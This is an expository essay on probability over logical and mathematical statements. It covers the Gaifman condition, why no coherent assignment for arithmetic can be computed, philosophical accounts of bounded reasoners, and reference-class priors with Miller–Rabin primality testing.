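The best argument for the Gaifman condition is that people learn generalisations from examples. Let φ(n) be "raven number n is black", and suppose that "all ravens are black" starts with probability 0.1. After someone sees that the first n ravens are black, the probability of the generalisation is 0.1 divided by the original probability that those n ravens are black. Under the Gaifman condition, this divisor falls towards 0.1 as n grows, so the probability of the generalisation rises towards 1. Without the condition, the divisor might only fall to 0.4, and the probability of the generalisation would then never exceed 0.25, however many black ravens someone saw. The difference of 0.3 is the probability that every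 raven with a number is black but some raven without a number isn't.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* applies the Gaifman condition to higher-order logic, whose quantifiers can range over functions and properties as well as individual objects. In this logic, ∀x φ(x) is short for an equation between the function that takes each x to the truth-value of φ(x) and the function that gives "true" for every x. The condition confines the probability to "separating" interpretations, in which any two different functions that the language can describe give different results for some argument that the language can name. Any false generalisation therefore has a counterexample that the language can name.

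Critics object that real experience is always finite, so a rule about infinite limits is irrelevant in practice. The paper argues that it is usually easier to obtain results about limits first and sharpen them later, and that these results help in finding good probabilities for finite problems.

The Gaifman condition isn't enough for learning, because a generalisation that starts at probability 0 stays there. Hutter and his co-authors therefore add a requirement that they trace to the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero is physically impossible. Equivalently, anything possible should have a positive probability. The strong version of the requirement, which covers every sentence that is true in some interpretation, conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For example, it gives "PA is inconsistent" a positive probability, while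 the Gaifman condition gives it 0.

A weaker version covers only the sentences that are true in some separating interpretation, which makes the two requirements compatible. To build an assignment that meets both, we can list these sentences, choose a separating interpretation for each, and give the chosen interpretations weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every generalisation on the list starts with a probability above 0, so the examples can raise it towards 1. This proves that such assignments exist, but it doesn't give a procedure that a computer could follow.

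### Why the condition removes all doubt about arithmetic

Someone can be unsure of each instance of a generalisation about ravens until they see the bird, but the instances of a generalisation about numbers are often theorems, which already have probability 1. Demski described the consequence in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (Laurent, 2013), a mailing-list thread about Hutter's work. An assignment that is coherent with respect to PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

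The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers, since we can rewrite any sentence of arithmetic with all its quantifiers at the front. We can decide a sentence without quantifiers, such as 3 × 4 = 12, by calculation, so PA proves or refutes it. Suppose the result holds for sentences with k quantifiers, and consider ∀x φ(x), which has k + 1.

- If it is true, then φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and all the other instances are true. Each has only k quantifiers and so has probability 1. Every finite conjunction of them also has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does ∀x φ(x).
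- If it is false, some instance φ(n) is false and has probability 0. The generalisation implies φ(n), so it can't be more probable.

A sentence that begins with ∃ is the negation of one that begins with ∀, so the result holds for it too.

For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and PA can prove each instance by finding the two primes. The Gaifman condition then gives the conjecture probability 1, even if PA can't prove it. In Gaifman's representation, the condition puts all the weight on a single extension of PA, true arithmetic, so someone who adopts it for arithmetic can't be unsure of any arithmetical statement.

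A reasoner who satisfies the Gaifman condition but doubts the axioms must still give every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of at least P(R), where R is the conjunction of the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic. This bound applies even to the twin prime conjecture, if it's true, while the earlier one covered only the outputs of programs.

No program can even approximate the assignment that gives true sentences probability 1 and false ones probability 0. To approximate an assignment, a program must output a sequence of estimates for each sentence that converges to the sentence's probability. Suppose a program did this. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to their own codes gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "from some stage onwards, the program's estimates for L stay below 1/2". If L is true, its estimates converge to 1 and can't stay below 1/2, so L is false. If L is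 false, its estimates converge to 0 and eventually stay below 1/2, so L is true. Both cases are contradictory, so the program can't exist.

Demski concluded that the condition seems useless for representing uncertainty about mathematics. Hutter replied in Laurent's thread that he had never meant it for that purpose and wanted a model of induction from data. If someone is unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2, he suggested, they should treat the axioms of PA as general hypotheses and facts of arithmetic as data, and their confidence in the axioms will then converge to 1. He also described the assignment as a gold standard to aim at, and compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no program can compute either. But he acknowledged that Solomonoff's probabilities, unlike those in his assignment, can at least be approximated. I think Hutter's first point settles the disagreement about ravens,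 but Demski is still right about number theory.

### Why no coherent assignment is computable

Without the Gaifman condition, some coherent assignments can be approximated, as Demski's construction shows, but none can be computed. A program computes an assignment P if, given any sentence and any margin of error, it halts with a number within that margin of the sentence's probability. Garrabrant and colleagues state that coherent assignments are uncomputable because they give probability 1 to every theorem, but that can't be the whole reason, since a program that outputs 1 for every sentence does the same. We also can't identify the theorems by checking which sentences have probability 1, because an undecidable sentence may have probability 1 too.

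The full proof uses P to construct a complete theory. Suppose a program computes an assignment P that is coherent with respect to PA. List all the sentences of the language, and build up a conjunction C as follows:

1. Let C be 0 = 0, which has probability 1.
2. Take the next sentence φ on the list. Estimate P(C ∧ φ) and P(C ∧ ¬φ) with smaller and smaller margins of error, until one of them is certain to be above 0.
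3. Replace C with that conjunction, and return to step 2.

Step 2 always finishes because the two probabilities add up to P(C), which is above 0, so at least one of them must be above 0. If P(C ∧ φ) is 0.003, for example, an estimate with a margin of 0.001 is at least 0.002, which is enough to show that P(C ∧ φ) is above 0. The program doesn't need to determine which probability is larger or whether one of them is exactly 0, questions that estimates alone might never settle.

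Let E be the set of sentences chosen in this way. E contains φ or ¬φ for every φ on the list. It is consistent with PA, because any conjunction that PA refutes has probability 0 and every C has positive probability. It also contains every theorem of PA, since the negation of a theorem has probability 0. So E is a complete consistent extension of PA, and a program can decide which sentences are in it.

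But no such program can exist. If it did, we could write another program, p, that checks whether E contains the sentence "p outputs 0", then outputs 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text.) Either way p halts, so PA proves what p outputs, and E contains whatever PA proves. If p outputs 1, then E contains both "p outputs 1" and "p outputs 0", so it is inconsistent. If p outputs 0, then E contains "p outputs 0", but p outputs 0 only when E doesn't contain that sentence. Both cases are impossible, so no program computes P.

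The proof uses only facts about the outputs of programs that halt, and Robinson arithmetic is enough to prove these. It therefore also applies to assignments that merely give R a positive probability, because the construction can start with R in place of 0 = 0. Computable coherent assignments do exist if R gets probability 0. For example, an assignment could give probability 1 to there being only one number, so that 0 = 1. A program can then work out the truth-value of any sentence by checking that one number. This assignment is coherent with respect to the laws of logic, but it is of no use for arithmetic.

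### Choosing between approximation and learning

Anyone who wants to approximate an assignment for arithmetic must give up the full Gaifman condition but might hope to keep part of it. Logicians classify sentences by their quantifiers. A Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, has the form "for every x, φ(x)", where a program can check φ(x) for any given x. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that φ(x, y)", where a program can check φ(x, y) for any given x and y. The twin prime conjecture is a Π₂ sentence because it states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

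We might at least hope that a reasoner becomes increasingly sure of a true Π₁ sentence as they see more of its instances. Will Sawin and Demski studied this at a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. They proved that if the probabilities of true Π₁ sentences converge to 1, and the probabilities also have "some plausible coherence properties", then some short true Π₂ sentences get arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit.

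A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose a program outputs estimates in stages, and its estimates for every true Π₁ sentence converge to 1. Suppose also that whenever the estimates for a sentence converge to 1, the estimates for every sentence it implies converge to 1 and the estimates for every sentence it contradicts converge to 0. Let Z be a sentence equivalent to the claim that, for every k and N, the estimate for Z is below 1/k at some stage after N. Z is a Π₂ sentence, and it's short because it contains little more than the text of the program.

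If Z were false, then for some k and N, the estimate for Z would never be below 1/k after stage N. This statement would be a true Π₁ sentence, so its estimates would converge to 1. But the statement contradicts Z, so the estimates for Z would converge to 0 and eventually fall below 1/k, which is a contradiction. Therefore Z is true, yet the program gives it probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. This happens even though the estimates for each instance of Z converge to 1, since each instance is a true statement about what the program outputs at some stage.

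This argument doesn't assume that the estimates for Z converge. If we require the estimates for every sentence to converge, and the limit to be coherent with respect to PA, then learning every true Π₁ sentence is impossible. We can show this by repeating the uncomputability proof with a more powerful computer.

Suppose P were approximable and coherent, and assigned probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence. A computer with an oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts, could then calculate P to any accuracy. To get within 0.001, it would use the oracle to find a stage whose estimate differs from every later one by at most 0.001. The computer could then build a complete consistent extension E as before, and E would contain every true Π₁ sentence.

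Let p be a program for this computer that checks whether E contains "p outputs 0" and outputs 0 if and only if E does not contain it. The trace of p includes the oracle's answers. PA can prove each correct answer that a program halts. Each correct answer that a program never halts is a true Π₁ sentence, so E contains it. E therefore contains the true statement about p's output, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

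So anyone who insists on a coherent limit has to choose between approximability and the Gaifman condition. *Logical Induction* requires approximability, and cites Sawin and Demski for the conclusion that this rules out the proposal by Hutter and his co-authors. Hutter said in Laurent's thread that any approximation should at least keep the Gaifman condition for "hypotheses of practical interest", and that he knew of no other method that handles them correctly.

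Demski's construction shows a drawback of choosing an approximable assignment. If a true Π₁ sentence is undecidable in PA, its negation has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ for some k, so the sentence always has probability below 1. Checking more of its instances can't raise that probability, because the instances already have probability 1.

The builder can still give a particular generalisation probability 1 by adding it to T as an axiom. For example, adding "PA is consistent" gives that sentence probability 1, although some other true Π₁ sentence will be undecidable in the new theory. But if the added generalisation is a false Π₁ sentence, PA can refute it by checking a counterexample, so the new theory is inconsistent and no assignment is coherent with respect to it.

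## Weaker rules for a reasoner who cannot prove everything

No program can compute a coherent assignment for arithmetic, and even someone who had such an assignment couldn't use it to decide which calculations are worth doing. A person with limited time therefore has to break at least one of the rules of coherence. Since the 1960s, philosophers have made several proposals about which rule to give up, but most of them allow either too little doubt or too much.

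### Requiring only what the person knows

Hacking's 1967 paper keeps the ordinary rules but applies them only when the person knows the relevant logical fact. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, describes the two rules that change:

1. If the person knows that φ is a logical truth, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If the person knows that φ and ψ exclude each other, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

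Someone who hasn't computed a remote digit of π can therefore give each of the ten possible digits probability 0.1. They know that exactly one of the ten is right, so the probabilities must still add up to 1.

Probabilities like these can help a person decide whether a calculation is worth doing. Suppose they can bet on which of two products of binary numbers is larger. The bets are worth $0.80 to them if they don't calculate and $2.40 if they do, and each step of inference costs $0.25. Calculating adds $1.60, so it is worthwhile if it takes six steps ($1.50) but not seven ($1.75). If they have taken four steps and find that five remain, they should carry on, because they can't recover the cost of the first four, and the remaining five cost $1.25, which is less than the $1.60 gain.

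The drawback of Hacking's rules is that a person can be certain of α and of α → β but still unsure of β, even though β follows in one step. They may not have put the two together. Hacking accepted this because he thought a rule forcing people to draw such conclusions would bring them close to omniscience, and the earlier induction along a proof supports him.

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that Hacking's rules no longer require any logical competence. Someone could be 80% confident that it is raining and only 60% confident that it is raining or snowing without breaking any of the rules, as long as they haven't noticed that the first implies the second. Hacking's test of irrationality was whether a gambler with the same knowledge could be sure of winning money from the person. Skipper and Bjerring quote Ellery Eells's 1985 reply that if the person hasn't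 noticed a mistake, such a gambler hasn't either and can't exploit it. The test therefore catches only people who are aware that they are incoherent.

### Treating "A implies B" as a separate sentence

Scientists sometimes discover that a theory implies something they already knew. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure. This seemed to be strong evidence for general relativity. But physicists were already certain about the orbit, and conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 changes no probabilities. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, now called the problem of old evidence, in 1980. Physicists learned in 1915 that the theory implied the figure, but a coherent reasoner would already have known that too.

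Daniel Garber's 1983 system allows this kind of learning. As Skipper and Bjerring describe it, the system covers only the sentences that matter for a particular problem and those that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". For each implication, it adds a new sentence, "A implies B". The system treats this sentence as atomic, with no internal structure that the rules apply to, so its probability can be strictly between 0 and 1.

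Let T be a theory, E the old evidence, and I the new sentence "T implies E". Suppose a physicist gives T probability 0.2, I probability 0.3, and T ∧ I probability 0.12. When the physicist finds the derivation and conditions on I, the probability of T doubles, to 0.12/0.3 = 0.4.

The new sentence needs a rule that connects it to real implication. Garber's rule is a version of modus ponens, which gives probability 0 to the combination of A, "A implies B" and ¬B. This rule has no effect on old evidence. E already has probability 1, so any combination that includes ¬E has probability 0, whatever I means. The rules would allow the physicist's numbers even if I meant "it is raining in Berlin". T became more probable only because the physicist thought that I was more likely if T was true (0.6) than if T was false (about 0.23), and the rules don't explain why anyone should think so. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism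 with a Human Face*, in the same volume as Garber's paper, adds to Garber's treatment of the problem.

Garber's reasoner must also be certain of every tautology in its language, and Eells objected that some of these are extremely complicated. Even a modest vocabulary can express such tautologies. Computers multiply binary numbers by applying "and", "or" and "not" to individual digits, so with about two thousand atomic sentences, one for each binary digit of two possible factors, we can express in one sentence that no two smaller numbers multiply to give a particular 300-digit number. If that number is prime, the sentence is a tautology, and Garber's reasoner must be certain of it. Skipper and Bjerring add that people miss logical consequences because reasoning takes effort, not because their vocabulary is small.

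### Limiting the sentences that a proof may use

Another approach is to ignore proofs that are beyond the person's reach. The obvious way is to limit their length, but then implication is no longer transitive. Suppose that only proofs of up to ten lines count. There may be a ten-line proof from A to B and another from B to C, while the shortest proof from A to C has nineteen lines. A then doesn't count as implying C, but the rules still force P(A) ≤ P(C), just as they did with chains of obvious entailments. Equivalence also stops being transitive, so sentences no longer fall into groups that share a probability.

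In his 2004 paper, Gaifman limits the sentences instead. We choose a finite set S of sentences and count only those proofs whose lines all belong to S, however long they are. If one such proof leads from A to B and another from B to C, joining them gives a proof from A to C whose lines also belong to S. Implication within S is therefore transitive, and the sentences fall into groups of equivalents, which make up a local algebra. In outline, the rules for probabilities are the usual ones with proofs inside S in place of all proofs:

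1. No sentence in S has a probability below 0.
2. A sentence with a proof inside S has probability 1.
3. If A implies B inside S, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
4. If S contains A, B and A ∨ B, and a proof inside S shows that A and B exclude each other, then P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

For example, S might contain the ten sentences about a remote digit of π, along with a short proof that exactly one of them is true. Giving each digit probability 0.1 then satisfies all four rules. A proof of the correct digit would need the lines of the calculation, which aren't in S. If we add them, the correct digit must have probability 1.

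Provability inside S is also easy to check, unlike provability in PA. A program can start with the axioms in S and repeatedly add any sentence of S that follows by modus ponens from two it already has. It can't make more additions than there are sentences in S, so it always finishes.

Whoever chooses S must choose its compound sentences carefully. If A and A → B both have probability 0.9, ordinary coherence requires B to have probability at least 0.8. The four rules guarantee this only if S also contains sentences such as A ∧ B and A ∧ ¬B, because the usual derivation relies on them.

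Adding sentences to S can turn an acceptable assignment into an unacceptable one. Suppose P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.5, and the only proof that A implies B uses a lemma outside S. Once the person thinks of the lemma and adds it to S, P(A) can't be higher than P(B). They could raise P(B) to 0.7, lower P(A) to 0.5, or set both to 0.6, and the rules don't determine which.

Seidenfeld and colleagues list weakening the algebra as one of two existing answers to Savage's complaint about remote digits of π. They object that it is unclear what a bet in a local algebra should pay. A ticket on the correct digit is worth 1, so a bookmaker who sells it for 0.1 is certain to lose 0.9. The price looks safe only if we count cases where the digit is different, which can never happen. They also ask why anyone's uncertainty should follow a restricted logic. A person may overlook a proof that lies entirely inside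 S, or learn from a colleague a result whose proof lies outside it.

Gaifman could answer the point about bets by borrowing Hacking's test and considering only gamblers limited to the same set S. The point about restricted logic is harder to answer, because S is supposed to represent what a person can work out, and nobody's reasoning fits a fixed list of sentences.

The other existing answer is I. J. Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an imaginary assistant who withholds some information from a statistician. If the statistician thinks of a digit of π as a number that the assistant has written down, they can be unsure of it in the ordinary way. But they must then ignore the number's definition, which they know, and this violates the principle that people should use all their evidence.

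### Allowing contradictory cases

The check for a finite list starts by striking out every row that T refutes. In effect, Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1975 that we leave some of these rows in. He argued that people treat some worlds as possible because the contradictions in them are hidden. Hintikka was writing about belief, but Skipper and Bjerring translate his idea into probabilities. A person's credence in A becomes the total weight of the worlds, possible or impossible, in which A is true. Someone can be certain of the axioms of PA and still give Goldbach's conjecture a credence of 0.9, even if PA proves it. The remaining 0.1 goes to impossible worlds where the axioms are true and the conjecture is false. Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella compared this approach with three others in 2011 and found that the four differ in what they can represent once probabilities are involved.

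We then need to decide which impossible worlds to allow. They could all obey a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept φ ∨ ¬φ as a general law. But a person must then be certain of every theorem of that logic, which is no more realistic. If an impossible world could instead contain any set of sentences, someone may give "it is sunny and windy" a credence of 0.8 and "it is sunny" a credence of 0.

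Skipper and Bjerring show that no middle position is stable, because the argument about chains of obvious entailments also applies to worlds. If a world contains A but lacks some distant consequence of A, then at one of the obvious steps between them it must contain the premises but lack the conclusion.

Robbie Williams has a different reason for allowing such worlds. Some philosophers respond to the liar paradox, which concerns sentences like "this sentence is false", by rejecting certain instances of φ ∨ ¬φ. Williams thinks a reasonable person could be unsure whether these philosophers are right, and so could give a simple tautology a credence below 1. He therefore requires certainty only about what must be true from the person's own point of view.

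Dogramaci objects that nobody could ever break Williams's rules. Suppose someone gives rain a credence of 0.5, snow 0.5, and "rain or snow" 0.75. This would be a mistake if they thought it couldn't both rain and snow, but we can always say they think it might do both. Similarly, a student who understands a correct proof and is certain of its premises can still doubt the conclusion without breaking the rules, because for that student the conclusion might be false.

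Williams replied that something other than people's credences might limit which worlds are open to them. For example, a person might accept classical logic, and this would exclude contradictory worlds even if the person sincerely claimed that a contradiction might be true. The rules would then place some constraint on credences, but Dogramaci reports a drawback, which Williams acknowledges. Someone who accepts classical logic and is confident of PA's axioms would also have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, assuming that PA proves it.

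### Counting steps of reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring conclude that we can't require moderate logical competence by restricting a person's credences at a single moment. They instead propose rules for how credences can change through reasoning. In their model, an impossible world can contain any inconsistent or incomplete set of sentences, and the person reasons by applying rules such as modus ponens inside each world. Someone who can take n steps can replace a world with one that also contains sentences provable from it in at most n steps, and the new world keeps the old one's weight.

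For example, suppose a person's credences come from two worlds.

| Weight | Sentences at first | What one step can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A, A → B | B |
| 0.4 | A → B, ¬B | ¬A |

At first the person is certain of A → B and has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in ¬B. They haven't yet drawn any inferences from these, so their credences in B and ¬A are both 0. After one step of reasoning, their credence in B can rise to 0.6 and their credence in ¬A to 0.4.

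Skipper and Bjerring prove in general that if B follows from A in at most n steps, a person with credence x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B by taking n steps. The person can also become certain of any tautology that has a proof of at most n steps.

Implication within n steps isn't transitive, just as it wasn't with a limit on proof length, but here this causes no problem. If A leads to B in six steps and B leads to C in another six, someone limited to ten steps can get from A to B but perhaps not from A to C. The rules cover only what a person can reach, so they don't require them to respect the whole chain from the start.

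Conditional credences need a new definition, because a world can contain A and B without containing A ∧ B. Skipper and Bjerring define the credence in B given A as the weight of the worlds that contain both sentences, divided by the weight of those that contain A.

The number of steps is only a rough measure of effort. It limits how far each new sentence can be from the old ones, but not how many sentences the person can add. In a single step, someone can infer "it is raining or φ" from "it is raining" for every sentence φ at once. The definitions also contain a small slip, because Skipper and Bjerring assume that there are finitely many impossible worlds, but also that each of the infinitely many inconsistent sets of sentences has one. This is easy to repair, since only finitely many worlds need to have any weight.

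A more serious problem is that, under these definitions, reasoning can raise a person's credence in a sentence but never lower it, because reasoning can add sentences to a world but not remove them. Suppose Mersenne gives "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" a credence of 0.9 and then finds a factor. He can add "2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime" to every world and become certain of it. But the worlds that contained "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" still contain it and keep their weight, so his credence in that sentence remains 0.9.

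One repair is to discard any world where the person has found an explicit contradiction and scale up the weights of the others. This leaves Mersenne with only the worlds that originally had a weight of 0.1, and his credence that the number is prime falls to 0. The repair wouldn't work for someone who started certain that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime, because every world would then contain a contradiction.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago raised a different objection, that the theory describes what people can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that people shouldn't make every inference within their reach, just as they shouldn't collect every available piece of evidence. Most of the conclusions would be useless. They do think the theory can excuse people from inferences they can't make, provided that people are obliged to do only what they can.

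### When a person ought to draw a conclusion

Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people shouldn't clutter their minds with trivial consequences of what they believe, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". But he thought that if a person is interested in a question, or ought to be, they should accept an answer that is a simple or recognised consequence of what they know. Dogramaci adopts this exception.

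Dogramaci uses this exception to explain an example by David Christensen. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she isn't confident that she is in danger. Christensen thinks her mistake shows why rationality requires people to respect logic, and that this requirement, taken to its limit, is logical omniscience. Dogramaci thinks her mistake is serious because she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the answer is one simple step away. Most people have no need to be interested in Fermat's Last Theorem, and its proof is much longer.

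Dogramaci combines Harman's idea with Hacking's. His rules apply only to sentences that the person is considering or ought to consider. They also apply to whatever the person is in a position to know, since otherwise people could escape the rules by refusing to draw conclusions. He then turns the rules into norms for revising credences:

- If a person has evidence that puts them in a position to know φ, they must adopt a credence of 1 in φ on the basis of that evidence.
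- If they can know that φ and ψ aren't both true, they must revise their credences so that φ ∨ ψ gets the sum of the other two.
- If they can know that φ isn't true without ψ, and their credence in φ is higher, they must lower it or raise their credence in ψ.
- If they can know that exactly one of several sentences is true, they must make their credences in those sentences add up to 1.

For example, suppose a detective knows that either the butler or the maid committed a murder, and that they didn't do it together. If the detective's credences are 0.7 for the butler and 0.5 for the maid, the detective has to lower at least one of them. The norm doesn't determine which, just as Gaifman's rules don't determine how to revise P(A) and P(B) after someone thinks of a new lemma. But the detective's reason for the change must be that exactly one of the two is guilty, so arriving by accident at numbers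 that add up to 1 isn't enough. Dogramaci thinks that norms about reasoning explain why credences should fit together at any one time, and that a list of these norms can be basic even if it is longer than a mathematician would like.

These norms don't require everyone to be omniscient, because a person rarely considers a whole proof at once. Someone who accepts the axioms and considers only the last line of a thousand-line proof can be unsure of the theorem without violating any norm. If they work through the proof, each line puts them in a position to know the next, and by the end the norms require them to be certain of the theorem.

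This depends heavily on what people are "in a position to know", a phrase Dogramaci doesn't analyze. He assumes that it covers simple deductions but not remote consequences that people have no proof of. Its boundary is therefore about as vague as the one between obvious and difficult inferences.

The norms also give little help to someone who needs a probability before they have a proof. Christensen compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which we can understand although no human can play it. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to make a move, whereas a person can often avoid forming an opinion. But a bookmaker who has to price a remote digit of π can't avoid it. If they know only that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, the norms require only that the ten probabilities add up to 1. Giving each digit 0.1 is acceptable, but so is giving 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the others.

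Even certainty that the digit is 7 would satisfy the norms, because they state when a person must be certain but not when it is wrong to be. Dogramaci would like a rule for when certainty is wrong but finds it hard to formulate. The rule can't forbid certainty about everything a person doesn't know. For instance, if God picks a real number at random, it may be reasonable to have a credence of 1 that it won't be 42, even though nobody can know this.

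### Different probabilities in different circumstances

Elga and Rayo keep every assignment coherent but allow a person to have more than one. They describe the person with an access table, where each row pairs a type of situation in which the person might have to choose with the coherent assignment that applies there. The person should choose the option with the highest expected value under the assignment for their situation. Their crossword solver has one row for situations where someone has mentioned the word "dreamt" and another for when nobody has.

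A coherent assignment would normally make a person certain of every tautology. Elga and Rayo avoid this by assigning probabilities to sets of possible worlds and allowing words to have different meanings in different worlds. In some worlds, "and" doesn't follow its usual truth table. A person who is sure that it is both sunny and windy can therefore still be unsure whether the sentence "it is sunny and windy" is true.

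Whenever a person who understands "and", "or" and "not" is attending to two sentences, the probabilities assigned in that situation must still follow the usual rules for those words as applied to the two sentences. For example, someone with "it is sunny" and "it is windy" in mind may not give "it is sunny and windy" a higher probability than "it is sunny". This requirement holds only in situations where the person is attending to those sentences, so the obvious steps of a difficult proof can be spread over many situations, none of which contains them all.

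Elga and Rayo show how reasoning works with another of Moriarty's schemes. One of his associates offers Watson a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S ∧ ¬W) ∨ S) ∧ (¬(W ∧ S) ∧ ((S ∧ W) ∨ W)).

The sentence is a contradiction. The first half is true exactly when S is, while the second half requires W to be true but not both W and S, so S must be false. Watson doesn't see this immediately and might start by giving the sentence a probability of 0.3, which would make the ticket seem worth £30.

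If he thinks about the sentence first, he can start by attending to S and ¬W. He learns that S ∧ ¬W is true exactly when both parts are, and he conditions every row of his table on this. He then attends to S ∧ ¬W together with S, and learns that their disjunction is true exactly when S is. Each step eliminates some of the worlds where the connectives behave strangely. By the end, the whole sentence has probability 0, so Watson declines the bet. Unlike Skipper and Bjerring's method, this one also lets Mersenne lose confidence when he finds a factor.

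Watson can treat thinking as one of his options. At a probability of 0.3, his expected profit from buying the ticket immediately is £25. If he expects to settle the question by thinking, he sees a 30% chance of then buying the ticket and making £95, which is worth £28.50. He should therefore think first if the effort costs him less than £3.50. However, working this out also takes effort, as does deciding whether to work it out. Elga and Rayo accept that at some point a person just has to choose without weighing the effort of choosing.

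Elga and Rayo's rule about connectives can still demand too much, as Dogramaci showed with an example from poker. A player about to receive a card from a shuffled deck correctly gives "the card is an ace" probability 4/52, "the card is a heart" 13/52, and both being true 1/52. The rule requires the player to give "the card is an ace or a heart" 16/52 straight away, but a sensible player might need a moment to work this out. Elga and Rayo agree this is a limitation. They expect that a realistic account of what people find obvious would be too messy for a short mathematical definition.

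False mathematical beliefs raise a further difficulty. A false statement of pure mathematics isn't true in any possible world, so every row of the access table gives it probability 0. Yet the logician Gottlob Frege believed that every concept has an extension, roughly the set of things that fall under it, until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that his system was inconsistent. Frege seems to have been wrong about sets, not just about words. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief depends on the whole table, so Frege could believe a statement without giving it a high probability in any row.

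This matters less to someone pricing a ticket on a remote digit of π. The ticket pays if a particular sentence is true, and a row can give that sentence any probability. But the theory then has to describe someone who hasn't calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th digit as unsure what the sentence means.

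## Estimating a single result without proving it

Dogramaci's norms give no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.91 as the probability that a digit far along in π is 7. Nearly everyone would choose 0.1, and the method behind that choice also works for other statements that would take too much work to settle. We find a class of similar questions and use the share of "yes" answers in it as a prior, the probability before any testing. Then we run quick tests, update the prior on the results, and stop when another test would take more work than it is worth.

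### Choosing a reference class

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives two standard examples. For a remote digit of π, the class is the other digits of π. Each digit from 0 to 9 makes up about a tenth of the digits computed so far, although nobody has proved that this continues forever. For "N is prime", the class is the whole numbers about as large as N. By the prime number theorem, about 1 in ln N of these is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If N has 435 digits, ln N is about 1,000, so the prior is about 1/1000.

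Both priors break the rule that theorems get probability 1 and refutable sentences get 0, since a calculation would settle either question. This does no harm as long as nobody involved can do the calculation. But suppose a bookmaker uses 1/1000 for every 435-digit number. A gambler can then sell the bookmaker tickets that pay out if a number ending in 4 is prime, which it never is. The class should therefore take account of anything that is easy to find out. Only 4/15 of all numbers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and these include every prime above 5. For a 435-digit number in this group, the prior rises to (1/1000)/(4/15) = 0.00375, or about 1 in 267.

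One number can belong to several classes that give very different priors. The Mersenne number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is odd and has a natural logarithm of about 46, which suggests a prior of about 1 in 23 that it is prime. But it also has the form 2ᵖ − 1 with p prime, and 9 of the 18 smaller primes p make 2ᵖ − 1 prime, which suggests a prior of 1/2. The first figure is too low because most small numbers can't divide a number of this form. Any divisor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 134, so nothing from 2 to 134 divides it. The second figure is too high because the other numbers in the class are smaller, and smaller numbers are more often prime. Coherence can't help us choose between the two priors, because 2⁶⁷ − 1 is provably composite and the only coherent probability that it is prime is 0.

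### Testing whether a number is prime

Gaifman's 2004 paper uses primality to show how quick tests can raise a low prior. The test, due to Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, picks a random number a below N and does a short calculation with it. For N = 91, we raise a to the 45th power and take the remainder on division by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. The remainder is 57 when a = 2, so 91 is composite (it has smaller factors). But 91 passes the test when a = 10, because the remainder is then 90.

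The number 91 passes for 18 of the 90 possible choices of a. A prime always passes, and an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the choices. The choices have to be random because, if a were fixed, some composite numbers would pass every time. For example, 2047 = 23 × 89 passes when a = 2.

Suppose N has 435 digits and passes ten tests. The prior odds that it is prime are 1 to 999. A prime is certain to pass all ten, while a composite number passes all ten with probability at most 4⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

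(1/999) × 1,048,576 ≈ 1,049.6.

The odds that N is prime are therefore at least 1,049 to 1, so the probability that it is composite is at most about 1 in 1,050.

The figure 4⁻¹⁰ is an upper bound on the chance that a composite number passes ten tests. A common error is to report it as the probability that N is composite after passing, which also depends on how common primes are among the numbers being tested. This makes the probability look about a thousand times smaller than it is. The error is most obvious after five tests.

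| Tests passed | Most often that a composite number passes them all | Odds that N is prime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always | 1 to 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | about even |
| 10 | about 1 in a million | about 1,049 to 1 |
| 50 | about 8 in 10³¹ | about 1.27 × 10²⁷ to 1 |

After fifty tests, a fault in the computer is a far more likely source of error than bad luck with the choices of a.

These odds describe a real frequency. If someone draws 435-digit numbers at random and keeps those that pass ten tests, on average at least 1,049 of every 1,050 they keep will be prime. The odds may not hold if N was chosen another way. If a rival supplies N from a list in which only one number in a million is prime, passing ten tests makes N only about as likely to be prime as not.

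The update also requires the probability that N passes the test given that N is composite. If N is prime, a coherent reasoner assigns probability zero to N being composite, so this conditional probability is 0/0. Violating coherence is harmless here because the bound of 1/4 comes from the random choice of a and applies to every odd composite number.

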